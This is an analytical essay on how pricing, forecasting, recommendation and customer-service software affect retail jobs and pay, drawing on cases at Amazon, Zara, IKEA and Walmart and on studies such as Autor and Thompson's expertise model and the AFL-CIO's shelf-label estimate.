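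The vendor managers who stayed spent more of their time checking the software. When its forecasts for white socks and other basic clothing kept turning out wrong, a review found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them misspellings. Amazon standardised the colours and the forecasts recovered. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second excerpt from the book, gives this example. It also includes an estimate from Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning work, that a vendor manager who once handled a few hundred products now handles 10,000 to 100,000. Amazon said his figures were only illustrative.

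One former vendor manager told Kantrowitz that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had become a product manager or a program manager, developing new products and projects inside Amazon. Others left to advise brands on how to sell on the site. According to a summary on Amazon's website, the programme was meant to reassign people, not eliminate jobs. Kantrowitz found the same pattern of moves by browsing LinkedIn, but that search and a handful of interviews don't show what happened to vendor managers as a whole.

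Amazon needed fewer buyers partly because of better software and partly because of its marketplace, where outside sellers list and price their own goods. Marketplace sales overtook the retail team's in 2015, and the marketplace's operating margin was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for retail. People at the company told Bloomberg that one marketplace employee would report faster growth than a team of 15 running a retail category. Amazon might well have cut back its buying teams even if its forecasts had stayed poor.

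Reassignment also depends on the company having vacancies. Amazon had more than 16,000 corporate vacancies in 2018. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, without naming the business units affected in January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two rounds came to nearly 10 per cent of its corporate workforce, as Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift* reports, and chief executive Andy Jassy had said in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce corporate headcount. A smaller round in December 2026 affected fewer than 1,000 people in books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources, according to Retail-News' *Amazon streicht erneut Stellen bei Kindle, Amazon Business und im Personalteam* (2026). Former vendor managers may have been among those who lost their jobs, but these reports give no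 separate figure for them.

### Why pay can rise in one job and fall in another

The vendor managers had other skills that Amazon wanted, whereas a stock clerk who no longer calculates orders mostly fills shelves. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a theory of why this difference matters for pay.

They define expertise as the ability to do a specialised task. Workers who have it earn a wage premium, and people who lack it are kept out of the work. Their model places workers and specialised tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker can do only the tasks at or below her own level. Each occupation combines specialised tasks with generic ones that anyone can do but machines can't. To work in an occupation, a person must be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. As technology improves, machines take over the specialised tasks, starting with those lowest on the scale.

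Suppose machines used to do tasks up to difficulty level 0.3 and can now do them up to 0.5. In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.4, only the 60 per cent of workers skilled enough for that task used to qualify. Machines now do all of the occupation's specialised tasks, so anyone can do the job. New workers enter and earn more than they did before, while those already in the job earn less. Employment rises at first, then slowly shrinks as automation continues.

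If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.8, the share of workers who qualify is still only 20 per cent. Machines now do more of the supporting work, so each worker produces more and her pay rises. Autor and Thompson expect employment in such occupations to fall relative to others, because the remaining work is more specialised on average and fewer people can do it.

In the simple task model, a group's pay depends on how many of its tasks machines take over. Here it also depends on which ones. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks no longer had to do basic bookkeeping and were left with problems that needed training to solve. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

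To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. They scored a task's expertise by the words used to describe it, treating rare words specific to one field, such as "conduit", as signs of specialised knowledge. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018. Cashiers scored 1.34 standard deviations below the average. The measure produces some odd results. Executives, for example, score low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

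Next, they used a language model to match tasks across the two years by meaning. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. They then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

Pay fell and employment rose, relative to other occupations, in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Employment and pay both rose in occupations that gained tasks, while in those that lost tasks, employment fell but pay did not.

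These are correlations, and an occupation's tasks might change because its pay had changed. Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. That calculation uses only the 1977 tasks, and it predicted the later changes in pay and employment. This makes the theory more convincing, although something else that affected the same occupations could still explain part of the pattern.

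### Is the inventory clerk a good example?

Their figures for the two kinds of clerk fit the theory very neatly. Pay is in constant dollars.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Mean hourly pay in 1980 | Mean hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |
| Bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |

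Employment of inventory clerks nearly tripled, while their pay fell by 13 per cent. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 31 per cent, while their pay rose by 39 per cent. In 1980, inventory clerks had been paid more than accounting clerks.

The period ends in 2018, and for most of it the technology was barcodes, databases and fixed reorder rules, so the figures provide little direct evidence about machine learning. They still help show what happens when a clerk stops calculating orders, because the remaining work is much the same whether a fixed rule or a learned forecast does the calculation.

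The growth of warehousing could also explain the extra jobs. The official definition in *43-5081 Stock Clerks and Order Fillers* (2001) covers both people who fill shop shelves and people who fill customers' orders from a warehouse. In 2025, about a million of the 2.8 million Americans in the equivalent occupation worked outside retail. More warehouses and online shopping would have created jobs like these even if clerks had not lost any expert tasks.

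Growing demand for workers normally raises pay, so the growth of warehousing can't explain the fall in pay by itself. Easier entry into the job can explain it, and so could weaker unions and a federal minimum wage that bought less in 2018 than in 1980. The most plausible explanation is that warehouses and large shops needed many more people, and the work had become simple enough for almost anyone to do.

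The occupation categories may also be a problem. The census system for classifying occupations "changed markedly in 2000", according to IPUMS's *ACS Occupation Codes (OCC)*. Autor and Thompson use categories designed to be consistent over time, but such matching is imperfect. If the later category includes shelf fillers whom the 1980 census put under another heading, recorded employment would rise and average pay would fall even though nobody's job had changed. The theory predicts the same pattern, so the clerks are better as an illustration than as proof. The result across 303 occupations is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any one category.

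### When machines count the shelves too

Autor and Thompson listed counting as one of the tasks that computers had left to inventory clerks. Cameras and shelf-scanning robots can now do some of that counting. Counting takes little training, so automating it would not make the job much easier to enter. It would not make the clerks' work more specialised either, because most of what remains is carrying goods and filling shelves.

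Their results on the number of tasks are therefore the better guide here. Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, without a clear fall in pay. If that pattern holds, shelf-scanning would reduce clerks' jobs or hours more than their hourly wages, which have little room to fall anyway. Picking online orders in the aisles adds tasks, which would have the opposite effect, although warehouse robots can take over some of that work too.

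The theory predicts that there will be fewer buyers and that they will be paid more, as long as software takes over the routine forecasts and leaves them the judgement about new products. Amazon's shrinking teams fit the prediction of fewer buyers, but there are no pay figures to test whether those who remain earn more. Kantrowitz writes that the vendor manager's job has lost some of its prestige. Amazon also automated part of the negotiating, which was some of its buyers' more expert work.

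## What happens to sales and service staff when software recommends and answers?

Sales staff decide what to offer each customer, and service staff respond to problems such as a missing parcel. Software now does part of both jobs. Recommender systems choose some of the offers, and language models talk with customers or draft replies for service staff.

### How a recommender system ranks products

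The method behind "customers who bought this also bought" needs only a record of who bought what. Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York described Amazon's version in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003). The software counts the customers who bought both of two products, then adjusts for how popular each product is. A common measure is

similarity = customers who bought both / √(buyers of A × buyers of B).

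Suppose that of 1,000 customers who bought a pasta machine, 300 also bought batteries and 200 bought a drying rack. A simple count would rank batteries first, but batteries are popular with customers in general. If the shop has 100,000 battery buyers and 400 rack buyers, a similarity score that adjusts for those totals is 0.03 for batteries and 0.32 for the rack, so customers looking at the pasta machine see the rack.

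This method gives no score to a product that nobody has bought yet, and it shows the same suggestions to everyone who looks at the pasta machine. Newer systems learn to predict purchases from records of past visits, which include what each shopper saw, what she had searched for and bought before, and whether she bought this time. For a new visit, the model estimates the chance that the shopper will buy each product. Scoring millions of products this way would take too long, so a faster method, such as the similarity score, usually picks a few hundred candidates for the model to rank.

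The retailer still has to choose what to rank by. If a shopper has a 12 per cent chance of buying socks that earn $3 in profit and a 2 per cent chance of buying a coat that earns $40, the socks are more likely to sell, but the coat has the higher expected profit, 80 cents compared with 36 cents. A salesperson on commission makes much the same choice. The shopper might have bought the socks without the recommendation, so a retailer needs an experiment to find out whether its recommendations add sales.

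Recommendation software covers one part of a shop assistant's job, suggesting what else a customer might like. It covers more of the job of an online merchandiser, who decides which products appear at the top of a page, and the first step of a stylist's job, narrowing thousands of garments to a few. Shop assistants also ask what a coat is for and fetch other sizes. Software that only ranks products can't do either, but language models can be used to ask the questions.

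### Amazon's editors and three later cases

In the late 1990s Amazon employed editors who reviewed books and chose which ones to feature on its website. Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013) describes how software known as Amabot replaced their hand-made pages with automatic recommendations, after tests showed that the recommendations could sell as much. In *Big Data* (2013), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier write that the recommendations sold far more, and that Amazon disbanded the group. Even if the software had only matched the editors' sales, Amazon would have had enough reason to replace them, because the software could make a different page for every customer at little extra cost. Customers also took over some of the editors' work by writing reviews without pay.

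The German fashion retailer Zalando cut 200 to 250 marketing jobs in Berlin in 2018. According to W&V's *Zalando ersetzt Marketing-Mitarbeiter durch Computer*, it moved some of the affected staff to other departments and negotiated severance agreements with the rest. Managers wanted to use customer data to personalise marketing further, but they also wanted the company's national branches to run more of their own marketing, so algorithms may not account for every lost job. The Local reports that Zalando planned to hire another 2,000 people at the same time, though those jobs may not have suited the marketing staff.

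Zalando has made other cuts since. Neerman reports one in *Zalando reorganises customer service, cuts 450 jobs*, and Eurofound records a January 2026 plan to close a content division with 180 jobs in Berlin. A reorganisation or closure is not by itself evidence that software took over the work.

At Stitch Fix, an American company that posts boxes of clothes to its customers, an algorithm ranks the stock for each customer, and a stylist picks a few items from the top of the list and writes a note. In June 2020 the company announced that it would lay off 1,400 stylists in California and hire about 2,000 in cheaper cities. It evidently still needed stylists but wanted to pay less for them. Software that makes the first selection probably makes such a move easier, because a new stylist doesn't have to know the stock.

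IKEA is the usual example of a better outcome. Reuters reported in June 2023 that the company's chatbot, Billie, had handled 47 per cent of customers' queries to its call centres over two years, and that IKEA had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021. Customers could pay for a remote consultation, so the advisers also brought in revenue. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the 8,500 now work mainly as advisers or whether they earn more.

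### Seven experiments on one shopping platform

Company cases can't show how many sales the software itself produced. Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan, Dante Donati and two colleagues measured this on a large platform that sells goods across borders. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, they tested generative AI in seven parts of the business between September 2023 and June 2024. In six of the tests, they randomly chose which customers got the AI version, and in the test of advertising titles, they randomly chose which products got it.

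| Task | What the comparison group got | Size of the test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | 44,614 customers | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | Sales up 2.9% |
| Describing products | Descriptions by people, or none | 4.8 million customers | Sales up 2.1% |
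| Writing marketing messages for phones | About 2,000 messages by people | 13.7 million customers | Sales up 1.6%, possibly by chance |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | Sales down 4.5%, possibly by chance |
| Contesting customers' demands to reverse card payments | Sellers, then outsourced workers | About 30,000 customers | Success rate up 15% |
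| Translating live service chats | Filipino agents replying in English | About 200,000 customers | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The platform's own analysts produced the last two results, and they gave no measure of statistical uncertainty.

The extra sales came from more people buying, with no clear change in how much each buyer spent. With the chatbot, the share of customers who bought rose by 21.7 per cent. Returns did not increase and ratings did not fall, so there is no sign that the AI led people to buy things they regretted. Fang and colleagues put the combined revenue gain from the first four tasks at about $5 per customer a year, before the platform pays for the goods and the software.

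Customers who had bought little in the previous month gained the most. In the latest version of the research, estimated gains also tend to be larger for small and new sellers, but most of the differences could be due to chance. That is weak support for Columbia Business School's summary, which lists small sellers among the main winners.

The 16.3 per cent figure comes from comparing the chatbot with no service, because the platform kept its limited staff for problems after the sale. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers who started with the chatbot and could be passed to a person spent 11.5 per cent more than customers served only by people, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

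These comparisons also suggest why the platform had left the questions unanswered. The difference between two of the results implies that human agents raised sales by about 20 cents per customer who asked a question. Even an agent paid $3 an hour earns that much in four minutes. Like Otto's ordering software, the chatbot mostly did work that nobody would have been paid to do, so this part of the sales gain displaced few people.

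Fang and colleagues did not measure staff numbers, hours or pay. They held staffing fixed during the tests to isolate the effect on sales, so the results do not show whether AI reduces employment, although Columbia Business School presents them under the heading "Productivity Without Job Cuts". The researchers warn that AI could later displace the people who do these tasks or help them do more. Higher sales from the same staff are compatible with either outcome. A retailer could also use the gains to keep its sales steady with fewer people.

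Some of the set-ups hint at what might happen to jobs. The AI handled payment disputes that sellers ignored, work previously done by three to five outsourced workers. Live translation could affect far more jobs. Agents who are native speakers of customers' languages cost about three times as much as the Filipino agents, so a tool that lets a Filipino agent chat with a Korean customer gives employers less reason to hire a Korean speaker. The tool could add jobs in Manila while lowering demand for a skill that earns higher pay elsewhere.

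### Software that drafts the reply

Many companies keep a person in the conversation and have software suggest what to write. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that isn't a retailer but sells business software to small firms. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, spent about 40 minutes on each chat, working out why a payroll had failed or why a customer couldn't log in.

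The tool used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, further trained on the company's past chats, with more weight given to those by its best agents. The company lacked the trainers and budget to give it to everyone at once, so agents on the same team got it at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared changes in the work of agents who had the tool with changes among those who did not yet have it. Managers chose who got it first and could have favoured stronger agents, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

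Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of the improvement came from learning. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

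If the number of problems stays the same, a 15 per cent gain means the company needs 13 per cent fewer hours of work. It could also hire cheaper beginners, or offer more support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, how many agents the company wanted or what kind of people it hired. Managers estimated that bonuses, which depended on targets for measures such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's pay. Beginners may therefore have earned more at first, unless the company raised the targets.

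### The same idea at a retailer

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Taobao's agents handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, often in several chats at once, and a typical chat lasts under eight minutes. The study covered 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Over four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had access to software that suggested a diagnosis and a solution.

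The gains were much smaller. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, but the whole chat became only 1.1 per cent shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Across the data, 38 per cent of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and that share did not change. Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer stayed the same, so agents who replied more quickly and politely could still have to refuse the same requests.

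One reason for the small effect is that agents used a suggestion in only about 29 per cent of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4 per cent. Even that would save little labour compared with the chatbot that Taobao's customers have to go through before they reach a person, because a chat that the bot resolves takes none of an agent's time.

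With the tool, ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents previously rated lowest and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth rated highest. These top agents also had slightly more customers return with the same problem. When they used the tool, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, which may explain the drop in their ratings.

These figures probably overstate how much the gap narrowed. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to improve the next, with or without new software, and those with unusually good ratings tend to decline. Comparing them with similar agents who lacked the tool should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest group is about as large as the whole rise in its ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that almost none of the rise was natural recovery. It is easier to believe that the gap narrowed at all, because Brynjolfsson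 and colleagues found the same at a different company and checked their data for this problem.

### Hiring and pay

Research that tracks hiring covers better-paid work. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms, some of which adopted GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. To separate the tool's effect from other differences between firms, they used the fixed dates on which firms review their software purchases. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of such a review, quarterly hiring of technical staff fell by 29 per cent after a year. The number of people leaving did not change, and hiring slowed mostly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding.

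We can't predict how many people a shop's call centre will hire from the effects of a programmer's tool, but the way the firms adjusted is still relevant because customer service, like shop work, has high turnover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of contact-centre agents leave each year, so an employer could cut hours by 13 per cent in about three months without dismissing anyone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a payroll study that also found losses among young workers in exposed occupations, mainly in employment rather than wages.

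The AI tool at the software company made agents, especially new ones, less likely to quit. Customers were more polite to agents who had it and asked for a supervisor less often. These changes improve an unpleasant job, but fewer departures also mean fewer openings for applicants.

### Customers who arrive with their own adviser

By 2026 many shoppers had consulted an AI before speaking to anyone in a shop. Retailers run some of these assistants. Best Buy's, called Ask Blue, answers product questions and directs customers to human support when they need it (Wassel, 2026, *Best Buy emphasizes expert support with AI shopping assistant*). Other shoppers use general chatbots to compare products.

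Screens in shops now answer some of the questions that staff used to answer. PYMNTS's *AI Is the New Sales Associate in Physical Retail* describes a touch screen at a Vitamin Shoppe store that gives product information, and fitting-room screens at Victoria's Secret and Foot Locker where customers can get styling suggestions or ask for another size. The fitting-room screens take over the advice, but an employee still has to bring the other size.

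Shoppers seem more willing to take advice from AI than to let it spend their money. *Consumers trust AI to advise* (Vartabedian, 2026) covers a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide, which found that people use AI to look for deals but don't want it to decide what they buy. *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026) reports a study's forecast that only a small share of consumers will give AI agents full purchasing power in the near future. Advice is therefore the part of selling most exposed to AI for now.

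Software that recommends products and answers questions changes what a shop assistant has to know. Retail TouchPoints' *Why Your Store Associates Know Less than Your Customers* (2026) argues that shoppers now often arrive better informed than the staff, who have only static product information to work from. Experts interviewed in Wassel's *Where do associates fit in an AI world?* (2026) say that staff need to support or build on what customers have learned from AI. For example, an assistant may have to explain why the laptop a chatbot recommended won't run a customer's software, which is harder than reading out the specifications.

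Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told CX Dive that consumers are more inclined to talk to store staff about sensitive or important decisions. That favours staff who fit hearing aids or sell kitchens over those who sell phone cases. These are mostly the views of analysts and the trade press, and none of them measures what has happened to sales jobs.

Retail staff report modest benefits so far. Retail Times' *Retail workers lag behind rest of UK workforce in AI productivity gains* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of more than 1,700 British retail workers, half of whom had used generative AI at work. Of those users, 48 per cent agreed that it saved them time. Only 23 per cent of all the retail workers surveyed had received formal training in it from their employer, and half expected it to do none of their current role in five years' time. They may be right and still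 lose work, because customers who get advice from software at home no longer need it from shop staff.

### Do sales jobs need more expertise or less?

In Autor and Thompson's model, the effect on staff depends on whether software takes over their expert tasks or their simple ones. One of the two main kinds of service software, the chatbot, answers simple questions such as where a parcel is, and leaves staff with the angry customers and the unusual cases. The other kind drafts replies for agents. It takes over expert work by supplying knowledge that agents used to build up over months, so more people can do the job.

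Product knowledge is one of the few specialised skills that sales staff offer. Recommender systems and customers' own AI assistants now provide much of it, while staff still carry stock, fetch sizes and take payment. The tools therefore probably reduce the expertise that most shop assistants need. The effect on pay may be small, because most retail salespeople's wages are already too low to include much of a premium for expertise. Specialists who sell electronics, furniture or cosmetics on commission have more to lose. Staff who can solve problems that a customer's chatbot got wrong may gain, but a shop needs fewer of them.

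IKEA's design advisers show that an employer can use the time it saves to create more skilled work. But the employer has to be able to sell that work, and a sock chain has less advice to charge for than a kitchen chain.

The drafting tools seem likely to hold down customer service agents' pay, even if beginners earn better bonuses at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that American firms spend $10,000 to $20,000 to replace an agent who leaves, and new agents spend much of their early time learning. If an agent can do the job well after two months instead of six, her employer loses less when she quits and has less reason to pay her to stay.

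## What happens to the staff who set and change prices?

Machine learning can take over much of the price-setting done by head-office staff. Electronic shelf labels take over most of the work of changing price tags in the shop. These labels don't require machine learning, because they only display prices sent by a person or a program.

### How software sets a price

Pricing software starts from each product's elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a jar of sauce costs the shop $2. If the shop raises the price by 1 per cent, it earns slightly more on each jar but sells fewer jars. Profit is highest at the price where the gain and the loss are equal. With p for the price, c for the cost and e for the elasticity, the gain per jar is 1 per cent of p, and the loss is e per cent of the profit on a jar, p − c. So p = e(p − c), which rearranges to

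p = c·e / (e − 1).

At a cost of $2, an elasticity of 4 gives a price of $2.67, and an elasticity of 3 gives $3.00. The formula works only for elasticities above 1, because below that a higher price would always bring more profit.

If the true elasticity is 4 but the software estimates 3, the shop charges $3.00 instead of $2.67. Assuming the elasticity is the same at every price, the shop sells 38 per cent fewer jars but loses about 6 per cent of its profit on them. A pricing mistake can therefore change the work of stocking a product far more than it changes the profit, although many customers would buy another brand, which would keep the total stocking work about the same.

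To estimate an elasticity, the software compares a product's past sales at different prices, allowing for things like the season. But if a shop discounts ice cream only in cold weeks, for example, its records pair low prices with low sales, and the estimate may wrongly suggest that customers hardly care about the price. Retailers can avoid this error by changing some prices at random. Even so, Stamatopoulos, in *Digital shelf labels help retailers and don’t hurt customers*, calls customers' responses to prices "notoriously difficult" to measure.

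End-of-season clothes need a different calculation, because the shop has already paid for them. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left, which will be worth nothing after the sale. The software forecasts that 75 would sell at $60, or all 100 at $40. It recommends $60, which would bring in $4,500 instead of $4,000 but leave 25 coats unsold.

### Zara's managers and the markdown software

Until 2007 the Spanish fashion chain Zara set its clearance prices through a manual, informal process. Caro and Gallien (2011) worked with its pricing team to replace this with a system that uses forecasts to calculate prices. They tested it in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish shops during the autumn and winter season of 2008, and clearance revenue rose by about 6 per cent. Local conditions could explain some of the increase, since the trial covered only two countries. Zara later used the process worldwide.

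The software only made recommendations, and managers could override them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) used data from seven clearance campaigns to study when managers did so. When the software predicted that a product would sell out before the campaign ended, managers followed its recommendations more often and made smaller changes when they didn't. The paper attributes this to managers paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. For example, a manager who focuses on stock would be uncomfortable with a plan that leaves 25 coats unsold, even if it earns $500 more.

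When managers had more prices to set, those responsible for Zara's own shops departed from the software's recommendations more often, while those responsible for franchises accepted more of them to save time.

Zara got managers to follow its pricing software more by changing what it showed them, without changing its calculations. According to UCLA Anderson Review, presenting the old measures differently was not enough, and the display had to emphasise revenue. Managers of countries where Zara owned the shops had already begun to consider this measure, and their adherence rose only slightly.

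Zara offers a weaker case for keeping people's judgement than the car-parts trial, where buyers had information about new products that the software lacked. Zara's managers seem to have been pursuing a different goal from the one the software was designed for, and the company could correct that with a better screen. But how often managers followed the software doesn't show whether a particular override was a mistake. A manager may have wanted the space for the next collection, a benefit the calculation might have left out.

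### What is left for pricing staff

*Markdowns in E-Commerce Fresh Retail* (2021) describes a test at Freshippo, Alibaba's grocery business, in which products that needed discounts were randomly assigned to either staff or software. The software's products reached 92 per cent of their sales targets, compared with 81 per cent for the staff's. But the software's products were already ahead before the discounts, at 39 per cent compared with 34. The discounts added 53 percentage points under the software and 47 under the staff, so the software's advantage was probably closer to 6 points than 11. These figures don't show whether the software or the staff made more money, because deeper discounts sell more stock.

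ASOS, a British online fashion retailer, tried two kinds of markdown software. One set discounts without estimating demand, and the other used estimates of how demand responds to price. *Promotheus* (2022) reports that both did better than the old manual process and that the second did best. Some of the improvement over manual pricing therefore came from applying a consistent rule, which doesn't require a demand forecast.

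Zalando's pricing team handles around 600,000 products at a time. During sales campaigns, it used to combine slow runs of its pricing model with manual analysis and rules of thumb. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a replacement that forecasts demand and then calculates prices, quickly enough to change them at least daily. If an analyst could review 500 prices a day, reviewing all 600,000 daily would take 1,200 analysts. Zalando would not have hired that many, which means much of the repricing is new work, like Otto's automated buying, rather than work taken from its staff.

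People still choose the software's goals. Freshippo's staff set the algorithm's sales targets and its upper and lower price limits, and ASOS adapted its system so that its operational teams could change tactics quickly. These tasks take more judgement than calculating thousands of discounts. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict fewer, better-paid pricing analysts, but the trials compare sales results, not staff numbers or salaries.

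### Changing the tags

Electronic shelf labels usually receive their prices over a wireless network from a central database, which is much faster than changing paper tags by hand. A Walmart store stocks more than 120,000 products and makes thousands of price changes a week. Index.vn's *Walmart rolls out digital shelf labels in US stores* reports that an employee in Portage, Wisconsin, where much of the store still had paper tags, said staff had nearly 1,200 prices to change on one Tuesday morning. If each tag takes a minute to print and replace, that is nearly 20 hours of work.

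Shop workers had little say over prices even before digital shelf labels. Walmart sets prices at its headquarters in Arkansas, and store staff carry out the changes. Fortune's *Digital shelf labels are supposed to save shoppers money* (2026) reports that workers in a New Jersey store, where labels have replaced about 90 per cent of the tags, can use an app to lower a price but not to raise it. The labels therefore remove manual work but leave staff with about as much discretion over prices as before.

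Electronic labels may add work at head office because they let a chain change prices more often than paper tags do. Replacing all 120,000 paper tags in a Walmart store would take 2,000 hours at a minute each, so no chain using paper would reprice everything daily. A chain with electronic labels could, but it would need software to choose the prices.

American chains have adopted the labels quickly. Kroger began using them in dozens of stores in 2018 and expanded to 500 in 2023, according to The Shelby Report (2026). Walmart had them in about 2,300 of its more than 4,600 American stores by March 2026, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Expand Digital Shelf Labels Chainwide* (2026). The trade press and unions expected the rest by the end of 2026, but Walmart promised them only "within the next year", which could mean early 2027. In April, its supplier Vusion described an accelerated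 roll-out, but in late September ABC News' *Walmart denies using personal info to set prices* (2026) still gave the March figure, so it is unclear how close Walmart is to finishing. New Jersey's one-year freeze on new labels may delay the roll-out there.

### Walmart's account and the workers' accounts

Walmart's *New Tech, Better Outcomes* (2024), written in the voice of an employee in Texas, says a price change that used to take one worker two days now takes minutes. Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026) describes a bigger saving, saying the work used to take several people days. Neither gives the number of prices involved or how often such a change happened, so we can't work out how many hours a store saves in a year. Walmart says staff use the time to help customers and keep shelves full.

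The labels save time on other tasks too. Staff can make a label's light flash to show where a product needs restocking, or where to find an item for an online order. So some of the work Walmart wants to move people into also takes fewer hours than before.

The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union that represents more than 800,000 grocery workers, disputes that the saved time goes to customers. Its policy counsel presented workers' accounts to a Senate subcommittee in August (Caron, 2026, *Testimony of Hillary Caron*). Alishia, who works in a Georgia grocery store, said that three members of the team that changed price tags had been moved to the overnight shift and were unhappy because they had been hired for different work.

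Her account partly supports the retailers, since the store kept all three employees and found them other work. But a full-time night job is worse for someone who wanted to work days, and retailers leave this out when they describe redeployment.

Eric, also in Georgia, said that customers keep knocking the labels off the shelves and that nobody has shown staff how to put them back. Hayley, who picks online orders in Minnesota, said that companies that automate pricing cut the people who do it and then cut hours in other departments. She was speaking about employers in general and didn't say how many hours her own store had lost. The UFCW chose these workers' accounts to support a ban on the labels, just as Walmart chose positive accounts from its employees. The UFCW's examples show that such problems can happen in a store, but they don't show how common the problems are.

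### The AFL-CIO's estimate

Glottmann and Cosby (2026) estimate that electronic labels in every American grocery store would affect between 44,223 and 191,633 jobs and cost workers $1.6 billion to $6.9 billion a year in wages. Their report, *Priced Out, Pushed Out*, comes from the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

The range comes from figures from two companies that sell the labels. Common Dreams reports that Pricer found a saving of about 5,200 hours a year at one store, while Vusion found about 600 hours over roughly six months, or 1,200 a year. Glottmann and Cosby applied each figure to nearly 60,000 grocery stores. The table reconstructs their calculation, using the published totals to infer the exact number of stores, the hours per job and the hourly wage.

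| Step | Vusion's figure | Pricer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per store each year | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| Multiplied by about 59,200 stores | 71 million hours | 308 million hours |
| Divided by about 1,607 hours per job | 44,223 jobs | 191,633 jobs |
| Total hours multiplied by about $22.60 an hour | $1.6 billion | $6.9 billion |

Common Dreams calls these full-time jobs, but 1,607 hours a year is only about 31 hours a week. At 40 hours a week, the range would be about 34,000 to 148,000 jobs. The wage also looks high for this work. The median for retail stockers is $17.34 an hour, and using that figure would reduce the loss to between $1.2 billion and $5.3 billion.

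Common Dreams also gives the loss per employee, $608 to $2,633 a year, which implies that the calculation covers about 2.65 million grocery workers. The estimated loss is therefore equivalent to 1.7 to 7.2 per cent of their jobs. If it were spread evenly, each worker would lose between half an hour and a little over two hours of work a week.

The estimate of hours saved per store is the weakest part of the calculation. Pricer and Vusion have a reason to publicise their best results, and a large supermarket changes far more tags than a small grocer. In a shop with ten average employees, Pricer's figure of 5,200 hours a year would be about a third of all the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a grocer that reported saving up to 50 hours a week, or 2,600 a year. Using that figure would halve the estimate to about 96,000 jobs, though the grocer probably saves less than 50 hours in a normal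 week.

The calculation also assumes that every grocery store adopts the labels and cuts every saved hour from its payroll. Glottmann and Cosby write that the labels could "impact" this many jobs, but UFCW's *New AFL-CIO Tech Institute Report Finds Electronic Shelf Labels Cost Workers Billions* (2026) describes this as as many as 191,000 jobs lost. If stores moved three-quarters of the saved hours to other work, the highest estimate would fall to about 48,000 jobs.

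### Are the saved hours cut or moved?

The sales pitch for the labels gives the unions some support. According to Caron's testimony, SOLUM, another manufacturer, calls "labor cost reduction" the labels' biggest advantage. ABC News also reports that the labels reduce Walmart's labour costs. A store that moves every saved hour to another task has the same wage bill as before, so its labour costs fall only if it pays for fewer hours or avoids hiring people it would otherwise have needed. A store with growing online orders could avoid hiring by having the staff who used to change tags pick those orders.

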